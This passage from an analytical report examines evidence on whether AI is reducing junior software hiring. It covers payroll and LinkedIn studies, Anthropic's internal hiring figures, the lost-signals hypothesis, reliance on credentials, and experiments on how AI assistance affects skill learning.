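The best-known evidence comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which uses records from the payroll company ADP on 3.5 to 5 million US employees a month, up to June 2026. The paper ranks occupations by how far language models could take over their tasks and divides them into fifths. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the two most exposed fifths, which include software development, fell about 11% after November 2022, while employment in the other three fifths grew about 10%. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations is therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). Among workers aged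 35 to 49, employment in the same exposed occupations grew about 10%.

*A proposal* also cites this research for a fall of nearly 20% in employment among software developers aged 22 to 25 from its late 2022 peak. That figure is a simple count with no comparison group, and it starts from the top of a hiring boom.

The gap has widened because employers have hired fewer young workers into exposed jobs since 2022. Those already in these jobs have become less likely to leave or lose them. Pay has barely adjusted. In the example above, a beginner could win the job back by accepting a salary a little over 10 lower, yet Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no clear link between young hires' starting pay and their exposure to AI. Companies with fixed pay ranges may not allow the lower salary. The data also exclude bonuses and shares, which can be a large part of an engineer's pay.

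The economists tested other explanations by comparing the most exposed fifth of occupations with the least exposed and controlling for other differences between them. The table shows the percentage-point gap in employment growth for workers aged 22 to 25 in two sets of firms.

| Controls | Firms in the data since 2018 | Firms in the data since 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| None | −17.9 | −19.3 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | −17.4 |
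| Remote work | −15.2 | −18.5 |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9.1 (borderline) | −5.9 (not significant) |
| All three | −8.0 (not significant) | −5.1 (not significant) |

Interest rates explain almost none of the gap, although the measure of sensitivity to rates comes from pre-2020 data and mostly reflects goods-producing industries. The gap also remains when the economists leave out computer occupations, so a slump in technology hiring can't fully explain it.

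Controlling for education makes a much bigger difference. It cuts the gap by at least half, but the reason is unclear. The pandemic may have left recent graduates less well prepared, which would have nothing to do with AI. Or AI may be best at the kind of knowledge that universities teach, in which case the control removes part of AI's real effect.

The most exposed occupations had also grown unusually fast for young workers during the pandemic. About 13 points of the 30-point relative fall since mid-2020 only reversed that growth, and the other 17 took these occupations below their earlier position. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also cite Frank and colleagues, who found that exposed jobs were deteriorating before ChatGPT.

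The gap between the most and least exposed fifths was smaller in the American Community Survey, a large government survey. By 2024 it was 2.2 points and could have been zero, compared with 13.2 points in the payroll data. But for professional, information and financial services, the gaps in the two sources were nearly the same, at 21.3 and 23.1 points. Many programmers work in these industries, so the payroll figures are probably a better guide to their prospects than to the whole economy's.

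The three economists call their results descriptive and do not claim to have isolated AI's effect. They now use a simpler measure than in earlier versions, so the current 19% cannot be compared with the 16% they reported in November 2025. By the new measure, the gap has grown from 15% to 19% since July 2025.

### Comparing companies instead of occupations

*Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (Hosseini and Lichtinger, 2025, updated May 2026) compares companies using LinkedIn résumés and job postings for about 280,000 US firms. It counts a firm as an adopter if the firm had advertised for someone to build generative AI into its work, and 10,433 firms had done so by March 2025.

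From 2015 to 2022, junior employment followed the same trend at adopters and other firms. Within six quarters, it then fell by about 9% at adopters relative to other firms, while senior employment kept growing. As in the payroll data, slower hiring explains the fall. Juniors at adopting firms became less likely to leave.

Firms that adopted AI tend to be large, and they may have differed from other firms in ways that affected junior hiring after 2022. Hosseini and Lichtinger compared juniors with seniors inside the same firm, which removes anything that affects both equally, and still found a drop of roughly 9%. They also found no sign that juniors at these firms had been especially sensitive to past changes in interest rates. Their method misses firms whose employees simply started using AI, which probably makes the estimate too small.

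Chen and Stratton's study of companies that track their engineers' activity seems to contradict this. After firms adopted coding agents, they found no significant change in the total number of employees on LinkedIn, and ruled out a fall of more than 2.9%. For engineers, whom they counted by activity in the tracking software, they could rule out only falls of more than 13.8%.

Both results can be true, because Chen and Stratton counted all employees together. Suppose a fifth of a firm's staff are juniors. If their number falls by 9% and nothing else changes, total employment falls by 1.8%, too small a drop for either estimate to rule out. If the firm hires more seniors at the same time, the total may not fall at all. The study provides good evidence against mass layoffs but little about beginners.

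Brynjolfsson and colleagues likewise found no widespread job losses when they looked at all ages together. Total employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations grew about 4%, compared with 6% for all occupations.

### Anthropic's own juniors

*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, October 2026) reported that the junior share of the company's technical hires had fallen from 27% to 9% since early 2025, and the junior share of its technical staff from 21% to 14%. Token Runner's *The Missing Junior* (2026) quotes these figures.

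These are shares of a fast-growing total. According to 华尔街见闻's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*, a Chinese account of the report, Anthropic tripled in size in a year. If its technical staff also tripled, a group of 100 that included 21 juniors would now be a group of 300 that included 42. Anthropic may well employ more juniors than before, but a beginner who applies now competes for a much smaller share of the vacancies.

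According to the same account, about a third of machine-learning managers and a fifth of software engineering managers had hired fewer people because of AI. This suggests that AI is doing work that new hires would have done. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark's explanation in The Decoder's *Anthropic doesn't need junior engineers anymore thanks to AI* suggests the same. He says the company hires more people with long experience because "the returns on intuition are much greater than before".

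Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Report on AI and Hiring Draws Doubt* (2026) says that outside researchers, speaking to the Guardian, questioned Anthropic's motives for the report because the company was expected to list its shares soon. A company that sells AI agents benefits when investors believe that agents can do the work of junior staff, which is a reason to treat Anthropic's explanation of the hiring figures with caution. The figures are less open to interpretation, but they describe one very unusual employer.

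### Has anyone isolated the loss of signals?

No study described here separates the loss of signals from the other causes. The closest is Galdin and Silbert's simulation of Freelancer.com, which removed the information in proposals and kept everything else the same. But it covers only small freelance jobs and has no category for beginners.

Voss's *A proposal* makes the most direct case for signals, arguing that junior hiring collapsed largely because nobody can tell which juniors will be good at the new job. Hiring a junior was always a gamble, and it is riskier when the employer has only just worked out what the job is and has no interview for it. This fits the worked example, but Voss offers no data that would rule out other explanations.

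The timing is evidence against lost signals as the original cause of the fall in junior employment. Hosseini and Lichtinger date its start to the first quarter of 2023, only months after ChatGPT's release. Written applications were starting to lose value then, but Hume's take-home test at Anthropic could still pick out strong candidates in 2025. AI could hardly have taken over much junior work by early 2023 either. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that firms stopped hiring for jobs they expected AI to do soon. If those firms overestimated AI, they may start hiring juniors again.

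The evidence about tasks is more direct. Hosseini and Lichtinger found that after 2023, tasks that AI can do became less common in AI adopters' advertisements for junior jobs, but not for senior jobs. In the payroll data, employment of young workers declined in occupations where people mostly have Claude do the work for them, with no similar decline where people mostly use it to help them work.

Even this does not rule out lost signals, because a model that can do a junior's tasks can also pass a test made of those tasks. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 weakened both the evidence that new graduates could offer and the demand for their work. It came out in November 2025 and beat the second version of Hume's test, and advertisements for juniors fell particularly sharply from December. The Chinese account singles out performance engineering, the job that test was for, as one where demand for juniors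 changed almost overnight.

Employers could help separate the causes of the fall in junior hiring by testing juniors in person. Suppose a large company gave all its offices the same AI tools and brought back a supervised test in half of them, chosen at random. If junior hiring recovered only in the offices with the test, lost signals would be an important cause. If it stayed low everywhere, the company would probably have less work for juniors to do.

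On present evidence, the fall probably has more to do with AI's effect on tasks, or employers' expectations of that effect, than with the loss of signals of skill. That loss may matter more from 2025 on, when models began to beat serious coding tests.

### Falling back on credentials

If employers rely more on credentials, graduates of famous universities should do relatively well. Voss cites The Pragmatic Engineer's finding that a growing share of newly graduated software engineers come from elite schools. But Hosseini and Lichtinger found that, at firms that adopted AI, juniors from middle-ranking universities suffered the largest relative decline, while those from the most and least prestigious ones lost less. The smaller decline for top graduates is consistent with employers relying on prestige, but the smaller decline for graduates of the least prestigious universities needs another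 explanation, perhaps that they cost less or do work that AI affects less.

Few engineering leaders count a school's prestige among the most important hiring signals. *Want a job in AI-era tech?* (Fore, 2025) reports a survey of more than 200 of them by CodePath, a nonprofit that trains people for technology jobs. When asked which signals matter most outside the interview, 38% named side projects or portfolios, 35% internships and 34% public code. Only 23% named a degree or field of study, and 17% the school's prestige. Certificates from training programs came last, at 4%.

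A company can value portfolios and still end up hiring from elite schools. Suppose 1,000 people apply for a junior job and reading a portfolio properly takes 15 minutes. Reading them all would take 250 hours, so someone first cuts the pile to perhaps 40 by university name, which takes a second to check. The engineering leader then picks the applicant with the best portfolio of the 40 and truthfully reports that portfolios matter most, though a beginner from an unknown college may have submitted a better one that nobody read.

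Referrals can have the same effect, since people who already work in software know others like themselves. Past reviews became slightly more important on Freelancer.com, and some open-source projects now limit what strangers can submit. These choices make sense for employers and maintainers, but beginners can't show a record until they get a first job, review or merged change.

### Learning less while producing more

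Programming by hand also taught beginners the skills they were trying to demonstrate. If AI does the work, a beginner may have weaker skills as well as weaker evidence of them.

Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested this with 52 professional software engineers who had to learn an unfamiliar programming library. They randomly assigned each engineer to work with or without AI, then gave everyone a quiz without AI. Yao reports that those who had used AI scored 17% lower and had not finished the task significantly faster. The gap was 0.74 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen AI user would beat a randomly chosen non-user only about 30% of the time. With so few participants, the true gap could plausibly be from about 0.2 to 1.3 standard deviations.

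In screen recordings, Shen and Tamkin saw that participants who handed the work to the AI learned least, while those who engaged with the material kept more of what they would have learned without it. But participants chose how to use the AI, so those who delegated may have been less interested or less able from the start.

The average effect differs across other experiments. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reviews one by Contractor and Reyes, in which 211 people took a supervised test. Access to an AI assistant raised their later unaided scores by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain remained a week later. The review also describes trials with 1,222 people in which AI improved immediate results but lowered later unaided performance by about 0.42 standard deviations.

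The conflict is smaller than it looks. In Contractor and Reyes's experiment, the people who gained had asked for explanations, while those who had the assistant write text lost their advantage when they could no longer use it. In the larger trials, the people harmed were mainly those who had asked for solutions instead of hints. Beginners can apparently learn from a model by asking it for explanations or hints, though none of these studies randomly assigned how people used it.

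*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants solved logic puzzles alone, then with the option of asking AI for help, and then alone again. In the last stage, people who had asked for help solved 3.42 items correctly per minute, compared with 3.86 for those who had not. Weaker participants may have asked for help more often, which could explain the difference. But participants' results with AI consistently overstated what they could do afterwards without it, and an employer who judges a beginner by an AI-assisted project could likewise overestimate the beginner's skill.

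If the job still requires some skill without AI help, such as noticing when a model is wrong, a beginner who never learns it may have trouble moving on to senior work.

Beginners may also learn less from colleagues. Anthropic's engineers say that questions they used to get from colleagues now go to Claude first, and some report less mentoring. A junior may get a better answer faster this way. But the senior engineer no longer hears the question, and so may not notice that the junior is solving the wrong problem.

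A single company has little reason to fix this. In Chen and Stratton's data, most reviews came from people who already knew the code, and juniors hired today could gain that knowledge in a few years. But a company that trains a beginner may lose them to a competitor as soon as they have a track record. Voss points out that everyone benefits from a supply of trained seniors, but each company would prefer that another pay to train them.

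### Can a finished product replace a record?

AI also lets beginners with no degree, employer or savings build and publish software that once needed a small team. In the Claude Code sessions described earlier, Anthropic found that people in every major occupation succeeded at coding tasks at nearly the same rate as software engineers. The people in other occupations were probably attempting easier tasks, so this does not mean an accountant programs as well as an engineer. But an accountant who understands an accounting problem can now build a tool for it and show that tool to employers.

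The same finding makes that tool weaker evidence. The number of new apps has surged while total use has not risen, which suggests that many such products never get users.

Users are harder to fake than code. Suppose two beginners each publish a booking tool for hairdressers. One has a polished demo, while the other has 30 salons that have used the tool every week for six months. A model may have written all the code for both tools, but the second beginner has probably had to fix bugs, answer complaints and decide which requests to refuse. An employer can ask about each decision or call one of the salons. Finding 30 salons takes time, confidence and perhaps a relative who owns one, so this signal also favors people with spare time and connections.

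Programmers without a track record can also show their skill through tests that are open to anyone. The best evidence that such tests can work is Hume's take-home, which found several strong engineers among new graduates. To do the same now, an employer needs a problem that AI models can't finish, or an in-person test that candidates take without them.

Employers have a financial reason to test beginners. Voss notes that juniors cost far less than seniors, and cites a figure that senior roles made up 71% of the growth in software job postings between May 2025 and May 2026. In the worked example, a working test raises the gain from hiring a beginner from 10 to 40, so it is worth up to 30 per hire to an employer who would otherwise choose beginners at random. It is worth up to 20 to one who would otherwise hire the experienced engineer, for a gain of 20. If AI has already taken over much of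 the beginner's work, as in the table's last row, even a perfect test might not be worth its cost.
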